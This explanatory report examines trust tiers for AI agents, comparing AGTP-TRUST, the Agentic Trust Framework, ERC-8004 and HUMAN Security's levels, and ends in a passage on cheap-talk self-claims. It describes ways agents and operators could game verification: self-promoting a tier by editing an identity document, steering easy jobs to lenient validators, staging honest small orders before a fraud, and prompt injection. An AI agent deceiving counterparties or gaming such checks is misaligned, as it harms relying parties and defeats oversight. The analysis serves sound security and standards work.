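# Trust tiers for AI agents: self-attested claims, independently scored behaviour and the evidence a high tier needs

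## What is a trust tier for an AI agent, and what can stand behind it?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by acting through tools, often without anyone approving each step. A trust tier is one of a few ranked classes for such agents, each with its own permissions or safeguards. Tiers are most useful when agents from different organisations have to deal with each other and neither organisation can inspect the other's system.

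Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent $20,000 to buy server hardware. The agent finds a supplier the company has never dealt with, whose own agent quotes a good price and promises delivery within four days. Should the purchasing agent place the order? This case is slightly ahead of current practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites agents from the firm Pactum that already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within fixed limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

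Without a tier, the purchasing agent can judge the supplier only by the conversation and whatever it can look up. A tier lets the company set its rules in advance. It might refuse to order from agents without a tier, allow $1,000 with payment on delivery at a low tier, and allow the whole budget at a high one. Somebody still has to gather evidence about the supplier's agent, but they can do so before the encounter, and many buyers can use the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls this graduated authority. Agents with little trust work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention.

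The company is the operator of the purchasing agent, the organisation that runs it and answers for it. It is also the relying party, which must decide whether to deal with the other agent and on what terms. A tier is often based on a trust score, a number meant to summarise how reliable an agent is, and a threshold, the score or result an agent must reach to enter the tier. Whoever sets the threshold can change how many agents qualify for a tier, even if the agents themselves haven't changed.

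Much of the evidence consists of attestations, which are signed statements. The signer attaches a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a certain key can produce and that anyone can check. The mark shows who made the statement but doesn't show that it is true. Reid and colleagues, in their glossary, reserve the word "attestation" for claims that a counterparty can use without taking the issuer's word for them. But they also say that signing a log record commits the signer to its accuracy without proving that the action happened.

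### Identity, capability and behaviour

A label such as "trusted supplier agent" may describe who runs the agent, what it can do, or how it behaves. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other two.

Cryptography is most useful for establishing who runs an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studies ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for public registries of agents. It points out that decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove its identity without a central registrar, establish no reputation for behaviour, and that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate only domains. The hardware supplier may hold a valid certificate and still run an agent that promises stock it does not have. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, agree that a verifiable identity does not make an agent trustworthy, but they treat it as a precondition because without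 it nobody can trace a fault or seek a remedy.

Correctly identifying an agent does not establish that it is acting within its authority. Riley (2026), in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, therefore distinguishes between identifying the software, checking that a user has authorised it, and knowing the entity behind it and how it handles data. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises $20,000 by mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The buyer's agent checks the limit only at the start and closes the deal above $10,000. Even if the seller had correctly verified the buyer's identity, it would hold an order that the buyer no longer authorised.

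Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to perform an action from its propensity to perform it under the conditions of actual use. One completed order is enough to show that the supplier's agent can process orders, but no run of honest quotes shows that it is unable to misquote. Proving that would take exhaustive testing of an agent that may have reason to hide what it can do. The buyer only wants to know how often this agent will misquote when it has a sale to lose, but neither a completed order nor a run of honest quotes settles that.

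*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity bind its operator, network address, model or software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. Including the version prevents a supplier from swapping the model under an old name and keeping a record that a different system earned. These facts can share one identity without being reduced to one score, and *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) argues for a trust profile with several dimensions instead. The purchasing agent must still decide yes or no, so somebody has to combine the dimensions into one decision. If the relying party does this, a buyer that pays in advance can give most weight to delivery, and one that hands over customer records can give most weight to data handling.

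### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

Reid and colleagues describe trust as a stance that one actor takes towards another, in this case the relying party towards the agent. Trustworthiness is the property of the agent that would justify that stance. Reputation is a public record from which others try to estimate trustworthiness. The three can differ, since a buyer may distrust a sound agent that nobody has heard of, or trust a bad one whose record somebody has inflated.

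Tomašev and colleagues define trust both as the buyer's degree of belief that the agent can do the task within the stated limits and the unstated intent, and as a private threshold that varies with context. These definitions fit together if the threshold is the degree of belief the buyer needs. An agent with a high reputation can then suffice for one order and fall short for another because more money is at stake, even though the buyer's estimate of the agent hasn't changed.

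A tier tends to merge how strongly the truster believes something about the trustee with how regularly the trustee is believed to behave that way. *Graded Trust*, Demolombe's formal treatment in modal logic, grades the two separately. A buyer may be nearly certain that one supplier delivers on time nine times in ten, and may suspect, from four deliveries, that another always does. Placing both in the same tier hides that the buyer knows a good deal about the first and very little about the second.

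### Who produced the evidence

Auditors commonly sort evidence by who produced it, and the same sorting works for agents. First-party evidence comes from the agent, its developer or its operator. Examples include the supplier's agent card, a machine-readable file in which the operator declares the agent's skills and how to reach it, and a test that the supplier ran and published on its own. Second-party evidence comes from someone who uses the agent, such as a customer or a company that deploys it. Third-party evidence comes from an outsider with no part in the transaction.

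Tomašev and colleagues set out when a buyer's own check will do, though they do not use these terms. A buyer with the tools, skill and authority can inspect the result directly, as with program code that either passes its tests or fails them. Otherwise it can hand the check to a specialised auditing agent, a certified human expert or a panel of adjudicators. The server order falls in between, because the buyer can count the machines on arrival but cannot readily find out whether the supplier's agent disclosed its budget to a rival bidder.

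Subcontracting makes evidence harder to classify as first-party or second-party. Suppose the supplier's agent hires a courier's agent. In the model Tomašev and colleagues propose, the supplier's agent monitors the courier's agent and sends a signed summary of its performance to the buyer, who never observes the courier. The summary is second-party evidence about the courier, because a customer wrote it, but it is also the supplier's first-party evidence about how carefully it supervises. The buyer relies on the supplier's ability to check the courier's work, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify the monitoring process.

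### Six things a relying party can lean on

Hu and Rong classify evidence and safeguards by what the relying party depends on. They find six bases of trust in the protocols that agents use to discover, pay and check one another.

| Basis | What the relying party leans on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | An agent card under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents |
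| Brief | A signed credential, usually from an outside issuer | A website's security certificate |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence about what ran or what resulted | An attestation from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor |
| Stake | Collateral that the agent's side forfeits for misbehaviour | A bond behind the validators who re-run a task under ERC-8004 |
| Reputation | Feedback and history from earlier dealings | Seller ratings in an online shop |
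| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Running the agent's tools inside a sealed software container |

Claims are easy to make, which makes them useful for advertising an agent but weak as evidence. Somebody has to say what an agent does before anyone can find it, and no authority could keep certifying changeable facts such as current availability. The supplier can sign its card and send it over a secure channel, which protects the text from tampering but doesn't show that it is true. A brief relies on an issuer's word instead of the supplier's. The relying party then needs a competent issuer, a firm link between the credential and the agent's key, and prompt revocation, since a credential can stay valid after the agent's conduct no longer merits it. Hu and Rong also count credentials that an agent issues to itself as briefs, so a brief may be first-party evidence in a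 more official format.

Cryptographic proof is stronger evidence, but it covers less. Done correctly, it can establish that a particular program ran and that nobody altered the output. If the program's pricing policy is to overcharge new customers, the proof only shows that the program followed that policy. Hu and Rong say that proofs establish integrity but not alignment, and they would use them only for high-impact steps because proofs take considerable resources.

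Stake works through incentives, so its strength depends on the amounts involved. Suppose the supplier posts a $5,000 bond and arbitrators can prove fraud half the time. The expected loss from cheating is $2,500. A supplier that cares only about money will be honest only when fraud would bring in less than that, so the bond is too small to protect a purchasing agent about to pay $20,000. Nor does a bond deter an attacker who wants to do damage and is willing to lose the money.

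Reputation is the basis closest to behaviour, because it draws on what the agent did in earlier dealings. It assumes honest feedback, lasting identities, and enough future business for the agent's side to care about its reputation. Constraint requires none of these conditions, and Hu and Rong treat it as a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. If the purchasing agent's payment tool refuses anything above $500, the company doesn't need to know much about the supplier, but the agent cannot buy servers.

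They conclude that no single basis is enough. They would use proof and stake to guard high-impact actions, briefs for identity and discovery, and reputation as an extra signal. Part of their reasoning is specific to language models. An agent with an excellent record can still act against it in the next conversation if it encounters a prompt injection, text planted in its input that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on known weaknesses of models and a comparison of designs. They ran no experiment comparing the six bases.

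Researchers disagree about how much an agent's reputation should count. Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permissions for routine, low-stakes work once its reputation score passes a threshold. Hu and Rong would let reputation influence ranking and the frequency of secondary checks, but never waive a core safety guarantee. They mostly agree when the stakes are high, where both want checks on the individual action whatever the agent's history.

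The six differ greatly in how well they support a tier that is supposed to reflect conduct. Reputation records what an agent did, and so does proof where it covers the agent's actions. The others describe the agent, vouch for it, give it a motive to behave well or limit what it can do. Descriptions also seem to accumulate before evidence of conduct does. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), who found many registrations under ERC-8004 but little operation, with the richer evidence concentrated in a small subset of agents.

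### From one organisation to the open internet

Where the agents meet determines which of these bases is available. Reid and colleagues describe three settings, which they call governance tiers, although these are tiers of environments, not of agents. The settings differ in the minimum set of common rules that binds any two agents in them. An organisation changes setting by choosing where to deploy, so the same agent may need quite different evidence from one month to the next.

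Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. If a company's purchasing agent queries its inventory agent about how many servers are in stock, the company knows where both agents came from, controls their permissions and can test them together. Trust based on this provenance can still be misplaced, because one agent may accept another's error as valid input and pass it on, but the company has the means to find out.

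Federated governance begins when several organisations deploy agents under an agreed framework, as in an online marketplace. The purchasing company can no longer examine the supplier's agent, but it can rely on the marketplace, which may verify members' identities, define terms such as "delivery", keep a shared log, name an arbitrator and require members to test their agents jointly. Reid and colleagues call this mediated trust. If the framework doesn't provide joint testing, the company can build imitation suppliers and test its own agent against them, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how real suppliers build their agents.

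An open environment has no framework and nobody to vouch for an agent. According to Reid and colleagues, that leaves only inference from behaviour, which they consider weak because the evidence accumulates only over repeated dealings and an adversary can stage it. A supplier's agent can fill twenty small orders perfectly, then take the payment for a large one and disappear. References from other agents may not help, because one person may control many of those agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

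They advise treating every unknown counterparty as a possible adversary. A company can then limit what its own agent can do, or it can adopt voluntary standards for identity and verification and deal with others who have done the same. The cryptographic standards for the second option exist, but there is no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, closed for websites. Riley reaches a similar conclusion in writing about personal data. Researchers have found that between 12 and 20 per cent of the add-on skills in repositories for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar systems are malicious. If filters cannot catch them all, he argues, the alternative is to list the skills that people can trust, which amounts to a two-tier scheme.

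A tier from an independent scorer would provide outside a marketplace what a marketplace provides to its members. The purchasing agent would still infer from the supplier's behaviour, but it would use tests that the supplier did not choose and could not easily stage, instead of its own few orders. The company would then rely on the scorer, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents can attack or capture the infrastructure that others use to verify them.

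## How do existing schemes sort agents into tiers?

Three published designs differ in how an agent enters a tier, what the tier allows it to do and what can demote it. AGTP-TRUST sorts agents by how thoroughly someone has verified who runs them. The Agentic Trust Framework promotes an agent inside one company as it builds up a work record. ERC-8004 has no fixed tiers. It provides public registries where relying parties can look for as much evidence as a deal warrants. The hardware supplier's agent could reach the top of one scheme without having done anything that counts in another.

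### AGTP-TRUST: tiers for identity and a score for behaviour

The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is a proposal for carrying traffic between AI agents in place of HTTP, which carries web pages. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), or AGTP-TRUST, defines the protocol's trust tiers. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that Hood, of the company Nomotic, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The task force has not adopted it. Hood describes version 03, from October 2026, as an early draft with several placeholder parts.

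Each agent has two documents. When an organisation called a governance platform registers an agent, it issues the Agent Genesis, a permanent signed record of the agent's origin. The Agent Identity Document describes the agent to anyone who looks it up, and it can change over time.

To enter Tier 1, "Verified", an agent must pass one of three checks at registration. Its operator can prove control of an internet domain by answering a challenge from the platform, much as website owners do to obtain a security certificate. The platform can instead enter the Genesis in an append-only log and keep a proof of the entry, which requires no domain. A hybrid check combines control of a domain with a signature from a blockchain address. Every Tier 1 agent also needs a certificate chain from a certificate authority and a software package in the .nomo format, on which Hood has a patent pending.

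Hood treats the three checks as equally strong, but they establish different things. Control of a supplier's domain links the agent to whoever runs that domain. A log entry shows that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody has replaced it since. If the logged record names a well-known supplier, the buyer relies on the certificates and the platform's care to link the agent to that supplier.

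Tier 2, "Org-Asserted", is for agents whose operator names an organisation without proving the connection, and for agents that a company uses only internally. Their identity documents must carry the warning "verification-incomplete", and client software must show users that the agent is not in Tier 1. Tier 3, "Experimental", is for development and testing. Its agents do not appear in the public registry, and nobody may deploy them in production.

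A Tier 1 agent is eligible to make financial transactions, delegate work and collaborate across organisations. A Tier 2 agent may only query documents and knowledge sources, unless it has a further certificate that ties its identity to the connection. It is unclear how much that certificate allows, because elsewhere in the draft Hood requires Tier 1 for anything beyond read-only queries. None of the Tier 1 checks involves watching the agent work, so the hardware supplier's agent could enter Tier 1 on its first day, before it had quoted any prices.

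A separate trust score between 0 and 1 reflects an agent's behaviour. A new agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60, and other parties should treat an agent at 0 as withdrawn. Hood insists that nobody confuse the score with the tier. He says a Tier 1 agent with a poor record may score 0.30, while a Tier 2 agent with a good record may score 0.85.

Hood models the score on consumer credit ratings. Credit bureaus use common identifiers but keep their formulas private, and he invites them to rate agents the same way. AGTP-TRUST therefore specifies the format of the score and leaves the formula to the issuer, so two issuers can give the same agent different scores. It also doesn't attach permissions to any score. The purchasing company has to decide whether it recognises the issuer, and then whether 0.78 is enough for a $20,000 order.

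An issuer can break the score down into five dimensions: provenance (the strength of the agent's identity), attestation (technical evidence about the software that ran), behavioural history, reputation among other agents, and compliance with policy. Hood's sample agent scores 0.78 overall, with 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history, 0.85 for compliance and no value for reputation. The identity check that earned the agent its tier therefore counts again in its score, and its overall score is higher than its behaviour alone would earn.

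Hood also advises issuers to let a low provenance value lower the whole score substantially. Hood illustrates how independent the two measures are with an unverified Tier 2 agent that scores 0.85, but an issuer that followed this advice would find it hard to give that agent such a high score.

Behavioural history includes how often an agent exceeded its permitted scope, zone or budget, how often it correctly escalated a decision, and how long it has been in service. A supplier's agent that promises stock it doesn't have may still stay within its scope and budget. Its false promises could lower the score if buyers' rejections counted towards it, but Hood leaves how to calculate this dimension to a later version.

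Misconduct can lower the score, but version 03 has no procedure for lowering the tier in response. Hood lists promotion and demotion as open items, along with withdrawing Tier 1 status from an operator that has lost control of its domain. The base specification, Hood's *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (2026), does include commands to suspend an agent or retire it permanently.

### Can an operator declare its own agent to be Tier 1?

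If the identity document and the Genesis give different tiers for the same agent, Hood requires the server to use the one in the identity document because, he says, this preserves the operator's intent. The server uses the tier in the Genesis only if the identity document gives none. If there is no Genesis either, the server must assign Tier 2.

Suppose a platform registered the hardware supplier's agent in Tier 2. The supplier then writes "1" in the tier field of the identity document and loads it on its own server. Under the precedence rule, the server must accept the new value. The "verification-incomplete" warning disappears because the server adds it automatically only at Tier 2. Servers should also send the tier in a header with every response, and a relying party may act on the header without opening the identity document. The purchasing agent would see a Tier 1 supplier with no warning.

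This breaks a rule, because a Tier 2 agent's identity document must give its tier as 2. But Hood does not require the server to compare the two documents. Version 09 of the base specification, from June 2026, does require the verification path, which names the check an agent passed, to match the one in the Genesis. If the supplier changes only the tier, its document will combine Tier 1 with the path "org-asserted", which belongs to Tier 2, and a careful buyer could notice the mismatch. If the supplier also changes the path, it violates the matching rule, but the two specifications conflict here because the precedence rule in AGTP-TRUST still obliges the server to keep the operator's value.

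In production, a registrar should sign the identity document, and it must first remove any signature the operator has put there. The supplier then cannot change the tier without breaking the registrar's signature. But the signature prevents self-promotion only if the registrar checked the tier against the Genesis before signing. Similarly, the check on the software package catches later edits but would miss a false tier that was in the package from the start.

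Hood also permits unsigned identity documents where an operator relies on a certificate for the connection. That certificate is optional, and Hood's *AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (2026) describes the base protocol's identity and authority headers as self-asserted without it.

The best protection is a check by someone other than the operator. AGTP agents can find one another through groups called overlays, and the coordinator of a Tier 1 overlay must test each applicant's claimed verification path. For example, the coordinator must refuse an agent that claims a verified domain unless a domain record matches the claim. This rule covers only admission to overlays, so a buyer who reaches the supplier directly has to make an equivalent check itself.

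Hood also expects buyers to decide which issuers of Genesis records they trust. That would help them spot records from invented issuers, but reputable platforms issue Tier 2 records too. Read literally, his rule for matching keys against a buyer's list would treat any record from a listed issuer as Tier 1, including Tier 2 records.

The draft therefore doesn't stop an operator from promoting its own agent to a higher tier, though a diligent buyer can find out. A buyer who reads only the header is relying on a self-attested claim. Hood forbids anyone to act on a trust score sent in a header, where no signature connects it to the issuer, but he allows them to act on a tier sent that way. Servers could remove much of this risk by comparing the two documents and using the lower tier.

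### The Agentic Trust Framework: promotion inside one company

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposes in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) that companies promote agents much as they promote staff. The framework's tiers limit what an agent may do without human involvement. In this scheme, the operator and the relying party are the same organisation.

An Intern can read data and report on it but cannot change anything. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out only after a person approves. A Senior acts alone on approved types of task and notifies people afterwards. A Principal runs a whole domain and refers only unusual cases to a person. If the company applied these tiers to its purchasing agent, an Intern would compare quotes for servers, a Junior would prepare an order for signature, a Senior would place the order within a spending limit, and a Principal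 would manage the supply of servers.

An agent needs to pass five gates at each promotion, covering performance, security, business value, incidents and approval by the people responsible.

| Requirement | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time at the lower level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy of recommendations or actions | No figure | Above 95% | Above 99% |
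| Availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Penetration testing as well | Adversarial testing as well |
| Business value | Success metrics, a baseline and stakeholder sign-off | A return-on-investment calculation as well | Same as for Senior |
| Incidents | No critical incidents | No critical incidents, root causes analysed, fixes verified | Same as for Senior |
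| Approval | Technical owner and business owner | Security team as well | Risk committee as well |

An agent needs at least 14 weeks to move from Intern to Principal. The framework sets minimum periods but no minimum number of tasks, so a purchasing agent that prepares three orders a week has the same four-week minimum as one that prepares three hundred.

Some of the gates measure things other than trustworthiness. A careful agent that saves no money may stay a Junior because nobody can make a business case for promoting it. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, is compulsory only for promotion to Principal, even though a Senior already acts before anyone reviews what it does. As a Senior, the purchasing agent could be placing its own orders before anyone had tried to manipulate it with a dishonest quote, unless the penetration test included one.

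The Cloud Security Alliance describes a Junior agent as one whose recommendations people accept more than 95 per cent of the time, but in its performance gate it lists the same 95 per cent as accuracy. The two measures differ when reviewers miss errors. Suppose a Junior agent recommends 200 orders, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers catch 8 of the 20. They accept the other 192, or 96 per cent, so the agent passes even though its accuracy is only 90 per cent.

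If the reviewers had caught all 20 errors, the acceptance rate would also have been 90 per cent and the agent would have failed. Careless reviewers therefore make promotion easier. Reviewers can also make it harder, by rejecting sound recommendations out of habit or because they know a better supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance names approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior level, but it doesn't connect this with the promotion figure. A company could detect careless reviewing by rechecking a random sample of accepted recommendations, or by mixing in orders with known faults to see how many the reviewers catch.

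The framework's one case study has the same weakness. An unnamed healthcare IT team started an agent as an Intern with read-only access for two weeks, then let it propose fixes as a Junior for four weeks. The team approved more than 95 per cent of its proposals unchanged. The published account doesn't report how many of the approved fixes worked, and it ends before any promotion to Senior. The case study shows that a team can run the process, but it is not evidence that agents promoted this way make few mistakes.

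At the Senior level, the 99 per cent figure is harder to interpret because people no longer approve each action in advance. The framework doesn't specify who must decide afterwards whether an action was right, or for how many actions. If a company counted every notification that drew no complaint as a correct action, the purchasing agent could reach 99 per cent simply because its colleagues were too busy to read the notifications.

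A Principal loses its level automatically after any "significant incident". The framework doesn't define the term, specify how far the agent falls, or set a waiting period before it can try again. A critical incident blocks a Senior's promotion, but the level's description does not make demotion automatic. More generally, the framework requires systems that can fall back to a lower level of autonomy when problems occur, a circuit breaker that halts an agent after repeated failures, and a manual kill switch that works in under a second. These controls can limit the damage before a committee could meet to reconsider the agent's level.

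A Principal level assigned by one company is hard for another to rely on. If the hardware supplier tells a buyer that its sales agent is a Principal, that claim is detailed but still self-attested, because the supplier's own staff counted the errors, classified the incidents and signed the approval. Two companies can also apply the same gates to very different work, so an agent that handles password requests without incident might hold the same title as one that negotiates contracts.

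### ERC-8004: more evidence when more is at stake

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a way for agents to find and assess one another on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Singh (2026) attributes the proposal to people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. Security is meant to be proportional to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis.

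ERC-8004's three registries are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can call. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that points to a registration file. The file describes the agent and lists where to reach it, for instance through its agent card. It may also name the kinds of trust evidence the agent supports. If it names none, the agent uses ERC-8004 only so that others can find it, according to Ethereum's text of the proposal.

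An agent only has to register to be admitted. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) notes that an entry in such an open registry means only as much as it costs to create. The same survey reports that people have inflated the count by registering one agent from each of many throwaway accounts, or dozens from a few accounts. ERC-8004 acknowledges that the registry can prove that a file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised skills work or that the agent is harmless.

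The owner can also transfer the agent by transferring the token. Feedback attaches to the agent's number, so a buyer of the token also acquires the record. A supplier with two years of honest sales could sell its identity to someone planning a single fraud. The purchasing agent would see the same number and history, so it would have to check whether the owner had changed.

The Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. In the original proposal, the blockchain recorded only that an agent had authorised a client to rate it, and the rating stayed in a file elsewhere. A later text put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain, with optional tags and a link to details such as proof of payment. Other smart contracts could use the score. Clients could revoke their feedback, and anyone could attach a response, for example to show that the agent had issued a refund.

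The January 2026 specification instead uses a signed value with a chosen number of decimal places, as the *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* shows, so feedback can be negative. The standard has no single official score, which Ethernal calls its most consequential design choice. Each buyer, or a scoring service the buyer picks, decides whose feedback counts and how to combine it. A plain average is a poor basis for a large order, since one person may control many of the accounts giving feedback.

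The Validation Registry is for stronger evidence. A validator might repeat the agent's work with its own money at stake, check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, or rely on protected hardware. It then records a result from 0 to 100, where 0 can mean failure and 100 a pass. The standard does not cover rewards or penalties for validators.

In Ethereum's text, only the agent's owner or operator can request a validation, and the request names the validator. The hardware supplier could therefore submit its easiest jobs to the most lenient validator and leave the rest unchecked. A buyer can guard against leniency by restricting its search to validators it accepts, but the supplier still chooses which jobs to submit. The validation method also has to suit the task. A validator can repeat the calculation behind a quote to check that the supplier's agent applied its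 price list correctly, but it can't check the delivery of forty servers by repeating it.

The purchasing agent might buy a $40 keyboard from a seller with a few good ratings from clients it recognises, since a bad choice would cost little. For the $20,000 server order, it might require a validated quote, a record of comparable deliveries and payment through a third party. ERC-8004 helps the agent find some of this evidence but doesn't specify which kind is needed for a purchase of a given size. The company must write those rules itself, in effect creating its own tiers, which fit its risks but which no other company has to recognise.

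The strongest evidence may not be available. The core registries launched on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, according to the forum thread on *ERC-8126*, a related proposal for verifying agents. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, published that June, found no working Validation Registry on the main networks it studied. *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, part of the documentation for Base, another Ethereum-compatible network, also lists contracts only for identity and reputation. A buyer who wants more security for a larger order may find only more ratings in the registries.

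ERC-8004 has no tiers, so an agent can't be demoted, but evidence against it can accumulate. Clients can leave bad feedback, and a validator can update an earlier result. Whether the agent loses business depends on what buyers look up. Its operator can also abandon the identity and register a new one, which hurts the operator only if buyers refuse to deal with agents that have no record.

### What a "high" label certifies

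HUMAN Security, a company that helps websites manage automated traffic, gives each agent a single trust level based on its identity and conduct. According to *Evaluating AI Agent Trust* (Guhathakurta, 2026), which describes the company's own product, every agent starts at Medium. An agent that signs each request with a cryptographic key can rise to High. HUMAN may also give High to an agent with a strong record of consistent behaviour and open self-identification. Websites use the levels to decide which agents may create accounts, reach the checkout or make frequent requests.

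HUMAN can lower an agent to Low for past abuse, inconsistent identification, or being easy to impersonate. It found that 5.7 per cent of the traffic presenting itself as AI crawlers or scrapers was fake. HUMAN also counts limited market adoption against an agent, so a new one may rate poorly without having done anything wrong. An agent with a valid key can lose its High level through malicious behaviour alone, unlike a Tier 1 agent under AGTP-TRUST.

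HUMAN's single label is easy for a website to use, but a shop cannot tell from "High" whether the agent has a long good record or a valid key and no known misconduct. AGTP-TRUST's separate tier and score would preserve that distinction, provided the buyer looks at both. The top marks of the four schemes mean the following for the purchasing agent.

| Top mark | Who grants it | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
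|---|---|---|---|
| AGTP-TRUST, Tier 1 | A governance platform, at registration | The operator controlled a domain, or the agent's record entered a log | How the agent behaves, and whether the tier on display is the one the platform granted |
| AGTP-TRUST, score near 1 | An issuer, by its own formula | The issuer found strong evidence of identity and good conduct | Whether another issuer would agree, and whether the formula counts false promises |
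| Agentic Trust Framework, Principal | The company that runs the agent | By the company's own count, over 99% accuracy and no critical incidents, plus security tests and internal approval | Whether the company counted correctly, and how the agent treats outsiders |
| ERC-8004, good ratings or validation results | Clients, and validators that the operator selects | Certain accounts were satisfied, or certain jobs passed a check | Whether the clients are independent, and how the unchecked jobs went |
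| HUMAN, High | HUMAN Security | The agent signs its requests, or has behaved consistently in the traffic HUMAN observes | Which of these earned the level, and whether the agent does its work well |

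## What are developers' own claims about their agents worth?

An operator usually describes its agent before anyone else has tested it, whether in a few lines of an agent card or in a long safety report on a commercial product. Such a description is a self-attested claim, meaning that no outside party has checked it. Its worth depends largely on what the operator stands to lose if it is false.

### What an agent card contains

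Under A2A, an operator publishes its agent's card as a file at a fixed path on its own domain. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card's fields for A2A version 1.0. The hardware supplier might fill in the main ones as follows.

| Field | The supplier's entry | What happens if the entry is false |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description (required) | "Server Sales Agent: quotes and sells rack servers" | Buyers contact the wrong kind of agent |
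| Provider (optional) | The supplier's name and website | Buyers may think they are dealing with another company |
| Version (required) | 2.3.0 | Buyers may rely on experience with a different version |
| Supported interfaces (required) | The agent's address and the protocols it accepts there | The connection fails |
| Capabilities (required) | Streams its responses; sends no push notifications | A request fails, or buyers miss a feature |
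| Security requirements (optional) | Buyers must present an access key | Buyers cannot log in |
| Input and output formats (required) | Text and structured data | The two agents cannot read each other's messages |
| Skills (required) | "Quotes servers in stock and delivers within four days" | Buyers find out after ordering, if at all |
| Signatures (optional) | A signature made with the supplier's key | The signature check fails |

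Suppliers have good reason to give the right address, because a wrong one would lose them the order. But a false entry under skills can win them orders, at least until buyers notice.

The protocol also treats these entries differently. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide from the foundation that now hosts the protocol, Ghumare (2026) calls the capabilities field a promise. An agent that doesn't declare push notifications must answer any request for them with a specific error. He gives no comparable rule for the skills field, which other agents read to decide where to send work, and he considers its sample requests closer to product copy than to documentation. Google Cloud calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed, but doesn't say how likely.

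This makes sense for discovery and routing. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, a client reads the card to work out whether an agent suits a task, how to phrase a request and how to connect securely. A2A assumes that the client can't see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. The purchasing agent wastes one message if it asks five suppliers for quotes and one doesn't sell servers. But the protocol doesn't check whether a supplier has stock or delivers in four days.

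Few companies publish agent cards. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, probed 22,341 web hosts from his catalogue of companies that offer software interfaces. Of these, 20,185 answered, but only 65 providers served a card. He graded only 10 of the cards as fully correct in form, which is probably too few, because he counted a field that version 1.0 requires as an error. In his own ratings, Lane gives providers credit for having a card because he considers it impossible to fake. Only someone who controls a provider's domain can put a card there, but the provider can write whatever it likes in it.

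### What developers publish about safety

Developers of well-known agents publish far more than a card, but little of it concerns safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to act with limited supervision, be open to the public, handle general tasks, and either attract wide interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The sample has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

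For each of 30 agents, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents as of 31 December 2025. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 agents. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, compared with 92 of the other 1,110.

Only four agents have their own system card, a developer's report on a system's risks and tests. These are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclose no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about third-party testing of 23 agents.

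Even the count of four may be too high. In a case study, Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with such a card. Their entry for Claude Code cites a section on misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, one of the models that can power it. A test of the model alone may leave out the agent's tools, memory and permissions, which also affect its behaviour.

The Index measures disclosure, not safety. The researchers ran no tests, and a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing gets the same blank entry as one that never tests. The sample also favours large developers and excludes specialised products, so it would leave out the hardware supplier's agent. But the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used different selection criteria and also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety.

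Developers have published internal results for only 5 of the 30 agents, so a buyer that rejected all the others would have few to choose from. Buyers might still treat silence as a bad sign, since a developer with good results has a reason to publish them. A mention of testing is not always much better than silence. For example, HubSpot reports that an outside firm ran a penetration test on its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results.

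### When does a claim carry information?

Suppose 100 suppliers sell servers and 70 of them normally deliver within four days. All 100 can put "delivery within four days" in their cards for free. The 70 prompt suppliers include it because it is true, and the 30 slow ones include it because they would lose orders otherwise. A buyer who picks a supplier that makes the claim has a 70 per cent chance of prompt delivery, the same as a buyer who picks at random. The claim therefore carries no information, even though most of the suppliers who make it are honest. Economists call costless statements like this "cheap talk".

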